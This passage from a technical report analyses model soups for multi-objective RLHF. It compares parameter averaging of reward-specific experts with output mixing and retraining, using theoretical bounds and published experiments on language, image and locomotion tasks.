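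The Taylor formula also assumes that H hardly changes between the experts, which is false for large updates. It is also false for a network built only from ReLU units. When only one layer is updated, the logits of such a network are piecewise linear in the weights, so H is zero almost everywhere and the logits bend only where the linear pieces meet. The bound β·range(e)²/8 still holds in both cases. A developer can measure e by running the soup and both experts on the same text and comparing their next-token logits, though this gives only the soup's distance from output mixing.

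The closest experimental test comes from image classification. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned CLIP, a model pre-trained on images and captions, many times on ImageNet with different training settings. They then compared averaging the parameters of pairs of the resulting classifiers with averaging their logits. The two methods had similar accuracy at small learning rates, and averaging the logits did better at high learning rates. This fits the local argument if higher learning rates leave the classifiers further apart. But all the classifiers learned the same task, and the comparison measured accuracy. Averaging parameters did better overall on images unlike the training data, so departing from the averaged logits can help on a measure other than J_w.

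Nie and colleagues adapt Wortsman and colleagues' analysis of this comparison to models that predict a vehicle's path. If L is the expected squared error (halved) and Δf is the difference between the two models' predictions, then

L(soup) − L(mixed outputs) ≈ −½ λ(1 − λ) [d²L/dλ² − E‖Δf‖²]

One argument that averaging parameters beats averaging predictions is that the soup's reward curve rises above the straight line between the experts, which makes d²L/dλ² positive. But a positive value is not enough. If a network's outputs are linear in its parameters, the curve still rises above the line, yet the two methods give identical predictions and the two terms in the brackets cancel exactly. Any difference between the methods comes from nonlinearity in how the outputs depend on the parameters, which may move a prediction towards the target or away from it.

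### Imperfect experts

The same reasoning applies when training leaves the experts short of their own optima, and Shi and colleagues bound the resulting loss in their Theorem 4. Let p_i be the exact optimum for reward i and π_i the expert that training produced. Suppose log π_i and log p_i differ by at most L for every answer, and the KL divergence from the reference to each of these policies is at most C. Then the geometric mixture of the trained experts falls short of the best policy by at most 2e^C·L nats, or 2βe^C·L in J_w.

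The range bound improves on Theorem 4. Up to a constant, the error in the mixture's log-probabilities is a weighted average of the experts' errors, so it lies between −L and L. Its range is therefore at most 2L, and the gap is at most β(2L)²/8 = βL²/2, with no condition on C. For L = 0.1, Theorem 4's bound on the loss is at least 0.2β, while the range bound is only 0.005β, so small training errors do little harm to a mixture.

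L can be large because it must cover every possible answer. If an expert's log-probabilities are off by 0.01 at each token, always in the same direction, L reaches 5 for an answer of 500 tokens, and the resulting bound of 12.5β is useless. Using the variance instead of L gives less weight to answers the mixture rarely produces.

Theorem 4 applies to the geometric mixture, not to a parameter average. A soup of imperfect experts has both bending error, with standard deviation s_1, and training error, with standard deviation s_2. The total error has a standard deviation of at most s_1 + s_2, so for small errors the gap is at most about (β/2)(s_1 + s_2)². Better merging can reduce only the bending error.

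### Rewards that are quadratic in the parameters

The second approximation leaves out probabilities altogether. Rame and colleagues replace each expected reward with a quadratic function that peaks at the corresponding expert, which is reasonable if the parameters stay in a small neighbourhood. In the simplest version, the reward falls equally fast in every direction:

R_i(θ) = R_i(θ_i) − η_i‖θ − θ_i‖²

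The curvature η_i measures how quickly reward i falls as the parameters move away from expert i. Setting the derivative of the mixed reward to zero gives the best parameters, Σ_i w_i η_i θ_i / Σ_i w_i η_i. This is a weighted average of the experts, so some soup is exactly optimal (Rame and colleagues' Lemma 2). Its coefficients are proportional to w_i η_i rather than to the reward weights w_i alone. At equal reward weights, if the second reward is four times as curved as the first, the best soup puts weight λ = 0.8 on the second expert.

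Lemma 3 covers two rewards whose curvature varies from one parameter to another. Write η_1^j and η_2^j for the curvatures of the two rewards in parameter j. If each parameter could have its own coefficient, the best choice would be

λ^j = w η_2^j / [(1 − w) η_1^j + w η_2^j]

Each parameter would then lie closer to the expert whose reward depends on it more. But a soup uses one coefficient for all parameters. The best single coefficient is a weighted average of the λ^j, with more weight on parameters where the experts' values differ more and the rewards are more sensitive. The remaining loss is the weighted variance of the λ^j around that average, multiplied by the sum of the weights.

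To turn this into a bound, let M be the largest ratio between the two curvatures in any parameter, whichever of the two is larger. M limits how far apart the λ^j can be. The Bhatia–Davis inequality, which limits the variance of a quantity with a known mean, minimum and maximum, then bounds the loss. Let Δ_1 = R_1(θ_1) − R_1(θ_2) be the first expert's advantage over the second on the first reward, and let Δ_2 be the second expert's advantage on the second reward. The loss of the best soup is at most

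w²(1 − w)²(MΔ_1 − Δ_2)(MΔ_2 − Δ_1) / {[w(1 − w)(M − 1)² + M]·[(1 − w)Δ_1 + wΔ_2]}

With w = 1/2 and Δ_1 = Δ_2 = 1, this simplifies to ¼[(M − 1)/(M + 1)]². The table assumes that each expert scores 1 on its own reward and 0 on the other, so either expert, or a coin flip between them, has a mean mixed reward of 0.5.

| Curvature ratio M | Best soup | Highest possible optimum | Largest possible loss | Minimum share of the possible gain over a coin flip |
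|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.750 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.778 | 0.028 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.917 | 0.167 | 60% |
| No limit | 0.75 | 1.000 | 0.250 | 50% |

A network with two parameters, a and b, shows where the last row comes from. Let the rewards be 1 − (a − 1)² and 1 − (b − 1)², and let training start from (0, 0). The first expert learns a = 1 and leaves b at 0, and the second learns b = 1 and leaves a at 0. Their average, (½, ½), scores 0.75 on each reward, but (1, 1) scores 1 on both. The largest loss therefore occurs when the rewards do not conflict. Adding both experts' updates to the starting model would reach the optimum, but interpolation coefficients must sum to 1, so this soup includes only half of each update.

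The soup's score of 0.75 does not depend on M. Under the quadratic model, its scores are R_1(θ_1) − λ²Δ_1 and R_2(θ_2) − (1 − λ)²Δ_2, so the whole trade-off front follows from the experts' own scores. The soup always satisfies linear mode connectivity, even in the last row of the table. A plot of a soup's front therefore can't show this kind of loss unless it also includes a policy that isn't on the line between the experts.

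Lemma 3 assumes that the curvature matrices are diagonal, or that one set of axes makes both diagonal. With two rewards, the lemma doesn't need this assumption, because a linear change of coordinates makes any two strictly concave quadratics diagonal at once, and averaging gives the same network in either set of coordinates. M then becomes the largest ratio between the two curvatures in any direction, not only along individual parameters.

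### Wrong coefficient or wrong path

An example from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, separates the loss due to a wrong λ from the loss due to staying on the line between the experts. It has two parameters, x and y, and two rewards:

r_1 = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r_2 = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The experts are at (1, 1) and (3, −1). At equal reward weights, the best parameters are (2, −0.6), with a mixed reward of −2.6. Averaging the experts with λ = w = 0.5 gives (2, 0), which scores −3.5. Xie and colleagues conclude that merging separately trained experts with the user's weights can land far from the optimum, and they use the example to motivate training the experts on mixtures of the rewards.

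But λ = 0.5 is a poor choice here. Along the line between the experts, the mixed reward is −4λ² − 10(1 − λ)², which is highest at λ = 5/7 ≈ 0.714.

| Parameters | Mixed reward | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible, (2, −0.6) | −2.600 | 0 |
| Best soup, λ = 0.714, (2.43, −0.43) | −2.857 | 0.257 |
| Soup with λ = w = 0.5, (2, 0) | −3.500 | 0.900 |

About 0.643 of the 0.9 loss comes from the coefficient and 0.257 from the path. A developer could therefore recover 71% of the loss by choosing a better coefficient, without any training.

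For this example, with M = 4, Δ_1 = 8 and Δ_2 = 20, Lemma 3 gives a bound of 0.617, more than twice the true loss of the best soup. The bound is loose because it summarises all the curvatures with a single number, M. A ratio of 4 in either direction allows ideal coefficients anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, but the actual ones are 0.5 for x and 0.8 for y. Using these two values as the limits in the Bhatia–Davis inequality gives 0.257, which is exactly the true loss.

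The proof of Lemma 3 also gives a simple formula for the best coefficient:

λ = wΔ_2 / [(1 − w)Δ_1 + wΔ_2]

The formula needs only each expert's score on each reward, not second derivatives. In the example it gives 10/14 = 0.714. The result equals w when the two experts have equal advantages on their own rewards, and otherwise shifts weight toward the expert with the larger advantage. The formula is exact only for quadratic rewards, but it gives a starting point for a search on held-out data. In discussing their own theorem, Shi and colleagues similarly note that even when some soup is optimal, the right λ may depend on w in a complicated way, so using λ = w can give a worse result.

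### Experts trained on mixtures of rewards

Nie and colleagues derive an exact gap for a different arrangement. Their system generates dangerous traffic scenarios for testing self-driving cars, and it balances how threatening a scenario is against how realistic it is. They train one expert with weight b on threat and 1 − b on realism, and the other with the weights swapped, where b is more than 0.5 and at most 1. The two rewards are quadratic with the same curvature, written η/2, and their separate optima are a distance D apart. If a user puts weight w on threat, the best soup loses

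(η/2)(w − w_c)² D²

where w_c is w itself if w lies between 1 − b and b, and otherwise the nearer of those two limits.

The loss is zero for any user whose weight lies between those of the two experts. Nie and colleagues set b = 0.9, so only users with a weight below 0.1 or above 0.9 lose anything. A user who cares only about threat loses (0.1)² = 1% of the difference in the threat reward between the two separate optima. The formula implies that the range of users with no loss, from 1 − b to b, shrinks to a single point as b approaches 0.5, although Nie and colleagues write in their discussion that a value of b closer to 0.5 serves a wider range of users optimally.

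This theorem assumes equal curvature, so it leaves out the loss that Lemma 3 measures. With b = 1, it reduces to the case of Lemma 2 in which every η_i is equal and λ = w is exactly right. The only loss it includes comes from users whose preferences lie beyond both experts.

Nie and colleagues also prove a bound for rewards that need not be quadratic. If each reward's curvature stays between a positive minimum m and a maximum L, the loss is at most a constant times ‖θ_1 − θ_2‖². The bound is loose. At equal reward weights with b = 1 and equal quadratic curvatures, it allows a loss of a quarter of an expert's advantage on its own reward, but the true loss is zero. This is because the proof adds the sizes of the two experts' gradients at the soup, although these gradients point in opposite directions and cancel at the best λ.

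The positive minimum curvature m is also hard to justify for a real network. The factors of a low-rank adapter, for example, can change in some directions without affecting the reward, so the curvature in those directions is zero and the bound is infinite. Nie and colleagues point out that weight decay, a training penalty on large parameters, adds curvature in every direction. But the bound then applies to the reward minus that penalty.

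### The missing KL penalty and the unmeasured curvature ratio

None of these quadratic results includes an explicit KL term, and all of them place the experts at the maxima of the rewards they were trained on. A softmax policy normally has no such maximum at finite parameters, because raising the logit of the best answer always increases the reward slightly. The KL penalty creates one. The lemmas therefore fit reinforcement learning better if each R_i stands for the penalised objective J_i, which the expert is trained to maximise. The proofs still work, because the weights sum to 1 and the weighted sum of the J_i is J_w.

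If expert i is exactly optimal, J_i(θ) equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence from the policy at θ to that expert. The curvature of J_i at the expert then depends on β and the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how sensitive a model's probabilities are to its parameters. The reward affects this curvature only by determining the expert's parameters. Two nearby experts have similar Fisher information, so M should be close to 1 and the best λ close to w, unless some direction is nearly flat for one expert and not for the other.

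The two approximations then agree. As the experts approach each other, M − 1 shrinks in proportion to the distance between them, and Δ_1 and Δ_2 shrink in proportion to its square. When the two advantages are equal, the bound in Lemma 3 is roughly proportional to (M − 1)²Δ_1, so it shrinks with the fourth power of the distance. Xie and colleagues' example, with M = 4 and no common penalty, is a better guide to experts that are far apart or only weakly penalised.

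Researchers rarely measure M, so it is largely unknown whether M is small in practice. The values of 2 and 10 that Rame and colleagues plot are illustrations. Measuring M would require comparing second derivatives in every direction of a space with billions of dimensions. Because M is a maximum, a single direction in which the experts barely differ could make it very large while adding almost nothing to the loss. So a large M would not prove that the loss is large, although a value near 1 would guarantee a small loss in the quadratic model.

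The indirect evidence is mixed. Rame and colleagues doubled the length of training for news summarisation and image captioning, and soups performed well at every stage. This suggests the experts stayed close enough for averaging to work, although the plots show rewards, not J_w. Soups did worse relative to retrained policies when the rewards were less alike, such as when Rame and colleagues added a detector of unsafe images to two measures of aesthetic quality. They suggest that dissimilar rewards may either push the experts further apart or increase M. Distinguishing between these explanations would require measuring both the distance between the experts and the curvature of their objectives.

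## Experiments against models retrained on the mixed reward

Nobody can compute the optimality gap of a real language model, so most experiments compare averaged models with models retrained on the mixed reward. The experimenter scores averaged models on held-out prompts at a range of interpolation coefficients (often λ = 0, 0.1, …, 1), retrains a model for each of several reward weights w, and plots the two trade-off fronts on the same axes.

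At a given w, the comparison can at best measure a difference between two gaps:

J_w(retrained) − J_w(soup) = gap(soup) − gap(retrained)

A soup that matches a retrained policy therefore has the same gap as that policy, however large that gap is. A front also doesn't show which λ produced each point. If the best compromise for w = 0.5 is at λ = 0.7, the plot looks just as good, so comparing fronts tests the path between the experts rather than the choice of λ = w.

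### Summaries, captions, images and walking

Rame and colleagues ran the first broad set of these comparisons. Their language experiments started from an instruction-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA-7B. They trained low-rank adapters with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and changed only the reward between runs. For summaries, one reward model scored completeness and the other faithfulness to the source.

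The captioning rewards measure overlap with captions written by people. BLEU1 counts matching single words and BLEU4 counts matching runs of four words, and both emphasise precision. ROUGE emphasises recall, and METEOR also accepts synonyms. Lower hypervolumes are better in this table.

| Task | Rewards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Completeness, faithfulness | Retraining ahead, 0.340 against 0.367 |
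| Reddit summaries | Completeness, faithfulness | Averaging ahead, 1.176 against 1.186 |
| Image captions | BLEU1, ROUGE | Equal, 0.140 each |
| Image captions | BLEU4, ROUGE | Averaging ahead |
| Image captions | BLEU1, METEOR | Retraining ahead |
| Image generation | Two aesthetic scores | Averaging ahead |
| Image generation | Two aesthetic scores, unsafe-image detector | Retraining ahead |
| Simulated humanoid walking | Speed, speed minus effort | Retraining slightly ahead |

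The area on news summaries is 8% larger for averaging, but that percentage depends on the position of the ideal point and would shrink if the point were more distant. Averaging and retraining ranked in opposite orders on the two summary tasks, even though both tasks used the same pair of reward models. Differences of this size may come more from the data or from chance in training than from averaging. The summaries were also only 16 to 32 tokens long, which left little room for errors that build up with length.

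On three other language tasks (technical questions, film reviews and a general assistant), Rame and colleagues trained only one mixed-reward model, with equal weights. The front formed by the averaged models passed through that model's point. This supports averaging in the middle of the front, but they did not test the rest of the front against mixed-reward models.

The captioning experiment also tested ways of choosing the coefficients. For a range of user weights on BLEU1 and ROUGE, Rame and colleagues tried setting λ = w and choosing λ on separate data. Both methods came close to the best available soup, so for these two rewards a badly chosen coefficient reduced performance only slightly.

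The experiments also compared the methods by number of training runs, assuming that users' weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that each user gets the best model available. Two experts and their averages served users better than two retrained models, because with retraining, a user whose weight falls between the trained ones gets a model trained for a different weight. Retraining needed many more than two runs to match averaging.

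### Does reward similarity explain the results?

Rame and colleagues found that averaging does better in image generation when the rewards are similar, and the same pattern appears in captioning. BLEU4 and ROUGE give high scores to largely the same captions, while tuning on METEOR lowers the scores on the other metrics.

Similarity between the rewards can't be the whole explanation, because it does not account for the reversal between the two summary tasks, which used the same rewards. In the walking task, both rewards included the humanoid's speed and differed only in whether they penalised large actions, yet retraining still did slightly better.

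The image experiment suggests that imperfect training is another factor. An average with 10% or 20% of the second expert scored higher than the first expert on the first expert's own reward, so the first expert had evidently not reached the best score available to it. A model retrained by the same procedure on a mixture of the rewards may also have fallen short of its best score, in which case an averaged model can outscore it by making up some of the shortfall.

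One captioning result shows that a soup's front can be improved. Rame and colleagues averaged the two experts with a model retrained on equal parts BLEU1 and ROUGE, and the resulting front was better than the one from the experts alone. They accept this as a limit on their hypothesis that soups are Pareto-optimal. The same training procedure could reach better parameters that were not on the straight line between the experts. They suggest training a few mixed-reward models as extra ingredients when the budget allows, and Xie and colleagues later developed a similar idea in *Bone Soups*.

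### Newer language models

LLaMA-7B dates from early 2023. In *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, Karouzos and Aletras (2026) make the same kind of comparison on four newer models: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.6-27B and Olmo 3 7B. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters.

The experiments used three tasks. In the first, models answered potentially harmful questions, and learned reward models scored the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. The second combined school maths problems with instructions about format, length or word use. The third, which only the two largest models attempted, was to rewrite a comment so that it kept its wording but gave fewer clues about its author.

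Karouzos and Aletras trained models with GRPO, which generates a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average, and with GDPO, a variant that standardises each reward within the group before combining them. With each method, they trained five "specialists", with weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on the first reward. In this report's terms, the specialists at 0 and 1 are experts and the other three are retrained policies. All runs used a KL coefficient of 0.2.

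The soups average the two GDPO experts at eleven settings of λ, so they should share both endpoints with the GDPO specialists and differ only in between. Higher hypervolumes are better in this table.

| Task | Model | Starting model | Averages | GDPO specialists | GRPO specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless | Olmo 3 7B | 0.367 | 0.624 | 0.463 | 0.471 |
| Helpful and harmless | Qwen3-4B | 0.620 | 0.737 | 0.739 | 0.756 |
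| Helpful and harmless | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.685 | 0.743 | 0.741 | 0.740 |
| Helpful and harmless | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.697 | 0.748 | 0.752 | 0.750 |
| Maths with instructions | Olmo 3 7B | 0.117 | 0.414 | 0.450 | 0.425 |
| Maths with instructions | Qwen3-4B | 0.490 | 0.593 | 0.593 | 0.586 |
| Maths with instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.466 | 0.685 | 0.675 | 0.695 |
| Maths with instructions | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.479 | 0.796 | 0.830 | 0.817 |
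| Rewriting | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.342 | 0.419 | 0.415 | 0.426 |
| Rewriting | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.341 | 0.360 | 0.422 | 0.441 |

The numbers behind the first row, which seems to strongly favor averaging, are inconsistent. On Olmo, the averages' helpfulness rises steadily with λ over a range of 2.95, so the two experts at the ends must differ by 2.95. But the five GDPO specialists, which should include those two experts, span only 0.53. Karouzos and Aletras do not explain the discrepancy.

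The rewriting rows have similar problems. On the 27B model, the specialists' privacy score rises steadily by 0.108 from one end to the other, but the averages' scores span only 0.054. On the 9B model, the averages cover a wider range of wording scores than their endpoints should allow. These three rows are poor evidence for or against averaging.

The other seven comparisons are more useful. The GDPO specialists lead in four, the averages lead in two, and one is a tie. The difference never exceeds 0.004 on helpfulness and harmlessness. It is larger on maths, where the averages are 0.036 behind on Olmo, 0.034 behind on the 27B model and 0.011 ahead on the 9B model. The averages achieve between 89% and 105% of the specialists' improvement in hypervolume over the starting model.

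That range somewhat overstates how well averaging does. Both sets include the endpoints, which account for part of the improvement, and the averages' eleven points fill in a front more finely than five. If both sets were evenly spaced on one straight line between the 27B model's two maths experts, the extra points alone would add about 0.014 to the averages' hypervolume, so the true shortfall there may be closer to 0.05 than 0.034. The lead on the 9B model is even less certain, because the maths test has only 300 problems, which gives a standard error of about two percentage points at 80% accuracy.

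Karouzos and Aletras also report the mean mixed reward when λ equals the requested weight, which should test the coefficients as well as the path. On maths with the 27B model, the GDPO specialists score 0.891 and the averages 0.852. But mixed rewards tend to be higher at the two endpoints, which both sets share and which make up two of the five specialists but only two of the eleven averages. If both sets moved in a straight line between these endpoints, the difference in spacing would account for about 0.025 of the 0.039 gap.

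### Adapters trained to be averaged

The near-tie between averages and specialists might suggest that both are close to the best these models can do. Karouzos and Aletras's own method, LambdaMix, shows otherwise. It has one low-rank adapter per reward, and the finished model is still a parameter average:

W(λ) = W_0 + (α/r) Σ_i λ_i B_i A_i

where r is the rank of each adapter and α is a fixed scale. The method averages the products B_i A_i, so no cross terms appear. What changes is the training, in which each update has four steps:

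1. Choose a λ and mix the adapters in those proportions.
2. Generate eight answers to each prompt with the mixed model.
3. Score the answers on both rewards, standardise each reward within the group, and combine them using the same λ as reward weights.
4. Update both adapters.

Training starts at λ = (0.5, 0.5) and gradually adds more extreme settings. Each adapter therefore learns from answers that both adapters generated together, whereas an ordinary soup trains its experts separately and averages them afterwards.

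At equal weights on Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix scored 5.586 for helpfulness and 8.487 for harmlessness. The GDPO specialist trained at those weights, from the stronger of the two sets of specialists, scored 5.040 and 7.747. LambdaMix beat all ten specialists on both scores at this setting. Its hypervolume was 0.874, against 0.743 for the parameter averages and 0.741 for the GDPO specialists. It needed 32,000 generated answers for training, compared with 64,000 for two experts and 160,000 for five specialists.

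LambdaMix does not always outperform the ordinary averages. On rewriting with the 9B model, it scored 0.386, while the ordinary averages scored 0.419. It moved ahead, to 0.438, only when Karouzos and Aletras stopped standardising each reward separately.

Three controls help locate the source of the improvement. Each has the same two adapters, initialisation and training budget as LambdaMix. A span is the difference between the highest and lowest mean scores as λ varies at test time.

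| Training on Qwen3.5-9B | Hypervolume | Helpfulness span | Harmlessness span |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ varies in the mixture and the reward | 0.874 | 1.93 | 1.98 |
| λ varies in the mixture only | 0.814 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| λ varies in the reward only | 0.796 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Both fixed at equal weights | 0.820 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

Karouzos and Aletras conclude that the mixture and the reward have to vary together. This is convincing for steering, because changing λ after training has almost no effect when either one is fixed. On maths, where the range of compromises contributes more to the hypervolume, the two controls that fixed one of them scored 0.662 and 0.632, while ordinary parameter averages scored 0.685.

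The last row matters more for judging soups. It shows a control trained with both parts fixed at equal weights, which makes it an ordinary retrained policy with an unusual adapter. Its scores hardly change with λ, so it can be treated as a single policy, whose hypervolume is the product of its two rescaled scores. That product is about 0.80 or more at every setting, compared with 0.787 for LambdaMix at equal weights and 0.726 for the GDPO specialist at equal weights.

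Two ways of training on the same equal mixture, from the same model and with the same number of answers, differ by at least 0.07, while the averages and GDPO specialists for that model and task differ by 0.002. The first difference could come from the second adapter, its initialisation or a larger movement away from the reference, and the controls do not separate these causes. The specialists that the averages matched were well short of the best reward pairs available.

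### A failure with a shared initialisation

The experts in the results so far began as capable models. *LEMUR* instead tests averaging on a simulated cheetah that learns to run. Two scripted teachers judge the cheetah. One weights forward speed at 0.6 and saving effort at 0.4, and the other reverses those weights. The experimenters inferred a reward model from each teacher's choices between pairs of movements, trained a policy on each reward model from the same initialisation, and averaged the two policies' parameters. The returns below are means over five random seeds.

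| λ | First teacher's return | Second teacher's return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2,332 | 1,485 |
| 0.4 | 1,029 | 636 |
| 0.5 | 820 | 498 |
| 0.6 | 896 | 546 |
| 0.8 | 2,428 | 1,548 |

*LEMUR* does not report returns for the experts (λ = 0 and λ = 1), so the full drop from expert to midpoint is unknown. But the midpoint network is also the average of the networks at λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.8, and its return is only about a third of either one's.

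*LEMUR* reports a welfare score of 4,886 for policies trained as compromises. The score is a weighted mean with two-thirds of the weight on the less satisfied teacher. Applying the same formula to the returns in the table gives about 605 at the midpoint and 1,840 at λ = 0.8. The comparison favors the trained compromises because their score takes the best from a set of policies, but that could hardly explain the eightfold difference at the midpoint.

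The averaged cheetah runs badly and gets a lower return under both teachers' rewards, rather than trading speed for less effort. Each teacher's return is a known weighted sum of a speed term and an effort term, so both terms can be recovered from the table. The reward for forward movement is about 4,030 at λ = 0.2, 1,460 at the midpoint and 4,190 at λ = 0.8.

The teachers' rewards were very similar, so this failure suggests that similar rewards are not enough for averaging to work. The starting point is the more likely explanation, since Rame and colleagues note that linear mode connectivity fails for networks trained from scratch. Two policies that share only their initial parameters must each learn to run, and their parameters may change a lot in different directions as they do. Language models tuned with small adapters have much less to learn, which is one reason to be cautious about applying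 the cheetah's result to them.

### Retrained models as a yardstick

When averaging and retraining perform equally well, the result can be hard to interpret. Rame and colleagues trained a model to locate objects in images, with separate rewards for small, medium and large objects. Retraining on a mixture of the three rewards gave about the same performance as the starting model, and so did equally averaging the three models trained on the individual rewards. The comparison cannot show whether the starting model was already a good compromise or whether both methods failed to find a better one.

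The fronts also leave out the KL penalty, so a soup can appear to beat the optimal policy, as in the three-answer example. Leaving it out could also hide an advantage of the soup, if the soup had a slightly lower reward than a retrained policy but stayed closer to the reference policy.

Rame and colleagues checked whether averaging damaged their summaries. They measured perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to another language model, and found that the averaged models scored between the two experts. This is good evidence that the text stayed fluent, but it does not measure the averaged models' divergence from the model the experts started from.

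Experimenters could supply the missing measurement with little extra work. They can estimate the divergence by sampling answers from each policy and averaging log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), then subtract β times the result from the mean mixed reward. The unknown constant Z_w cancels when they compare two policies, so this would give the difference between the soup's gap and the retrained policy's gap, up to sampling error, but not the size of either gap.

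Standardising the rewards complicates even that calculation. GDPO divides each reward by its standard deviation among the answers to the same prompt, which differs between prompts and changes as the policy learns. A reward that varies little among those answers therefore counts for more than its weight suggests. Karouzos and Aletras acknowledge that such an update need not optimise any fixed weighted sum of the original rewards. The KL coefficient has no fixed value in units of reward either. GDPO therefore trains the specialist at w = 0.5 towards a different target from the π_w* of the exact formula, and the same is true of the two experts in the soup.

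Finally, averaging reduces noise. Suppose each training run ends at its ideal parameters plus an independent random error with variance σ². An equal average of two experts then has error variance σ²/2, compared with σ² for a single retrained policy. Rame and colleagues suggest that this may explain why soups sometimes outperform retraining. When they repeated captioning runs with different random seeds, averaging two models trained on the same reward mostly reduced the variation and covered only a small part of the front.

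A soup can therefore match a retrained policy even if it loses some performance by staying on the line between its experts, because averaging also cancels some of the training noise. Averaging two retrained runs with different seeds would give the retrained policy the same benefit. Another solution is to skip retraining and compare the soup with output mixing of the same experts, as Shi and colleagues do, so that both methods start from the same training errors.

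## Experiments against mixing the outputs of the same models

Output mixing and parameter averaging can start from the same experts, so researchers can compare the two methods without further training, changing only how they combine the experts.

Output mixing is also close to the true optimum for the experts' implicit rewards, β log(π_i/π_ref), even if the experts were trained badly. It falls short only because it normalises at every token instead of once per answer. If J_w uses the implicit rewards, the soup's gap to the optimum is therefore output mixing's J_w minus the soup's, plus the loss from normalising at every token.

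Real experiments differ from this ideal by scoring answers with the original reward models and leaving out the KL penalty. They also often set λ = w, which adds the loss from a badly chosen coefficient to the loss from averaging.

### Three experts on Llama 2

Shi and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B on a public dataset of assistant conversations to get a reference policy. From it they trained three experts with PPO, one each for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. They combined the experts both by mixing outputs and by averaging parameters with λ = w, at ten settings of the reward weights, and scored the answers on 2,000 test prompts.

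The "random expert" column below gives the mean mixed reward from picking an expert for each prompt with probabilities w. The "best expert" column gives the mean mixed reward of the single expert that does best at those reward weights. Both follow from the experts' own scores.

| Reward weights (helpful, harmless, humor) | Random expert | Averaging | Output mixing | Best expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
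| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 1.28 | 1.35 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.06 | 1.14 | 1.27 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 1.05 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Equal | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
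| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.06 | 1.27 | 1.19 | 1.37 |

Output mixing scores higher at seven settings and averaging at three. The paper's headline figure, a 12.8% improvement over averaging, comes from the equal-weight setting, where output mixing scores 0.44 and averaging scores 0.39. That percentage depends on the reward models' arbitrary zero point. Adding 1 to every score would leave the gap between the methods unchanged but reduce the improvement to 3.6%. At (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), averaging leads 0.70 to 0.61, a wider margin than output mixing has at equal weights.

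Over the ten settings, the mean score is 0.68 for a random expert, 0.73 for averaging and 0.79 for output mixing, so averaging improves on a random expert by about half as much as output mixing does. At equal weights and at (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), averaging does worse than a random expert, so linear mode connectivity fails at those weights for at least one of the rewards.

More surprisingly, the last column shows that at every setting one expert alone earns a higher mixed reward than either combination. At equal weights, for example, the humor expert scores 0.66. As the three-answer example showed, the optimal policy need not earn the highest reward, and the humor expert may have moved much further from the reference. But Shi and colleagues did not measure that distance. Their version of output mixing always takes the most probable next token, so, as they point out, it gives no sampling policy whose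 KL divergence they could measure. Drawing tokens at random from the mixed distribution would have given them one. Without the divergence, we cannot tell from the table which method has the higher J_w.

### How much of the difference comes from the coefficients

At all ten settings, the parameter average scores higher than output mixing on helpfulness and lower on harmlessness and humor. Averaging wins overall at three settings, all with a weight of at least 0.4 on helpfulness. Setting λ = w seems to give the helpfulness expert more influence in the parameter average than in the output mixture. If so, a different λ should remove some of the difference.

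| Combination | Helpful | Harmless | Humor | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output mixing, equal weights | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Averaging, equal coefficients | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Averaging, λ = (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.44 |

Averaging the parameters with λ = (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) gives nearly the same three scores as mixing the outputs with equal weights. The 12.8% improvement from output mixing therefore disappears when the averaging coefficients are chosen better, and it is not evidence that parameter averaging can't reach a comparable compromise.

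Changing the weights used to average parameters probably wouldn't close the whole gap with output mixing. Output mixing at (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) scores 0.49 for helpfulness, 0.10 for harmlessness and 0.91 for humor. If scores change evenly between the averaged models at (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), the model halfway between them would score about 0.50, 0.10 and 0.79. It would roughly match output mixing on helpfulness and harmlessness but score 0.12 lower on humor.

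### Two rewards, and a comparison with retraining

Shi and colleagues also plotted trade-off fronts for pairs of rewards and added retrained policies to several of the plots. These fronts depend less on the choice of λ = w.

For Reddit summaries scored for quality and faithfulness, the front for output mixing was generally above both the front for averaging and the retrained policies. For the assistant, output mixing clearly beat averaging on all three pairs of rewards, but retraining beat output mixing on harmlessness and humor. A third experiment used Alpaca-7B and experts trained with DPO, which learns directly from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Output mixing again generally beat averaging, and retraining did slightly better than output mixing.

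If the experts were exactly optimal and output mixing had no token-level error, no retrained policy could have a higher J_w. When a retrained policy earns a higher reward than output mixing, the cause must be imperfect experts, the token-level error, or a larger movement away from the reference. A plot of rewards cannot distinguish these causes.

Shi and colleagues also tested deliberately undertrained experts. They used DPO to tune one Mistral-7B expert each for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity, stopped training early, and combined the three at equal weights. The scores below are for the version with the ordinary KL penalty.

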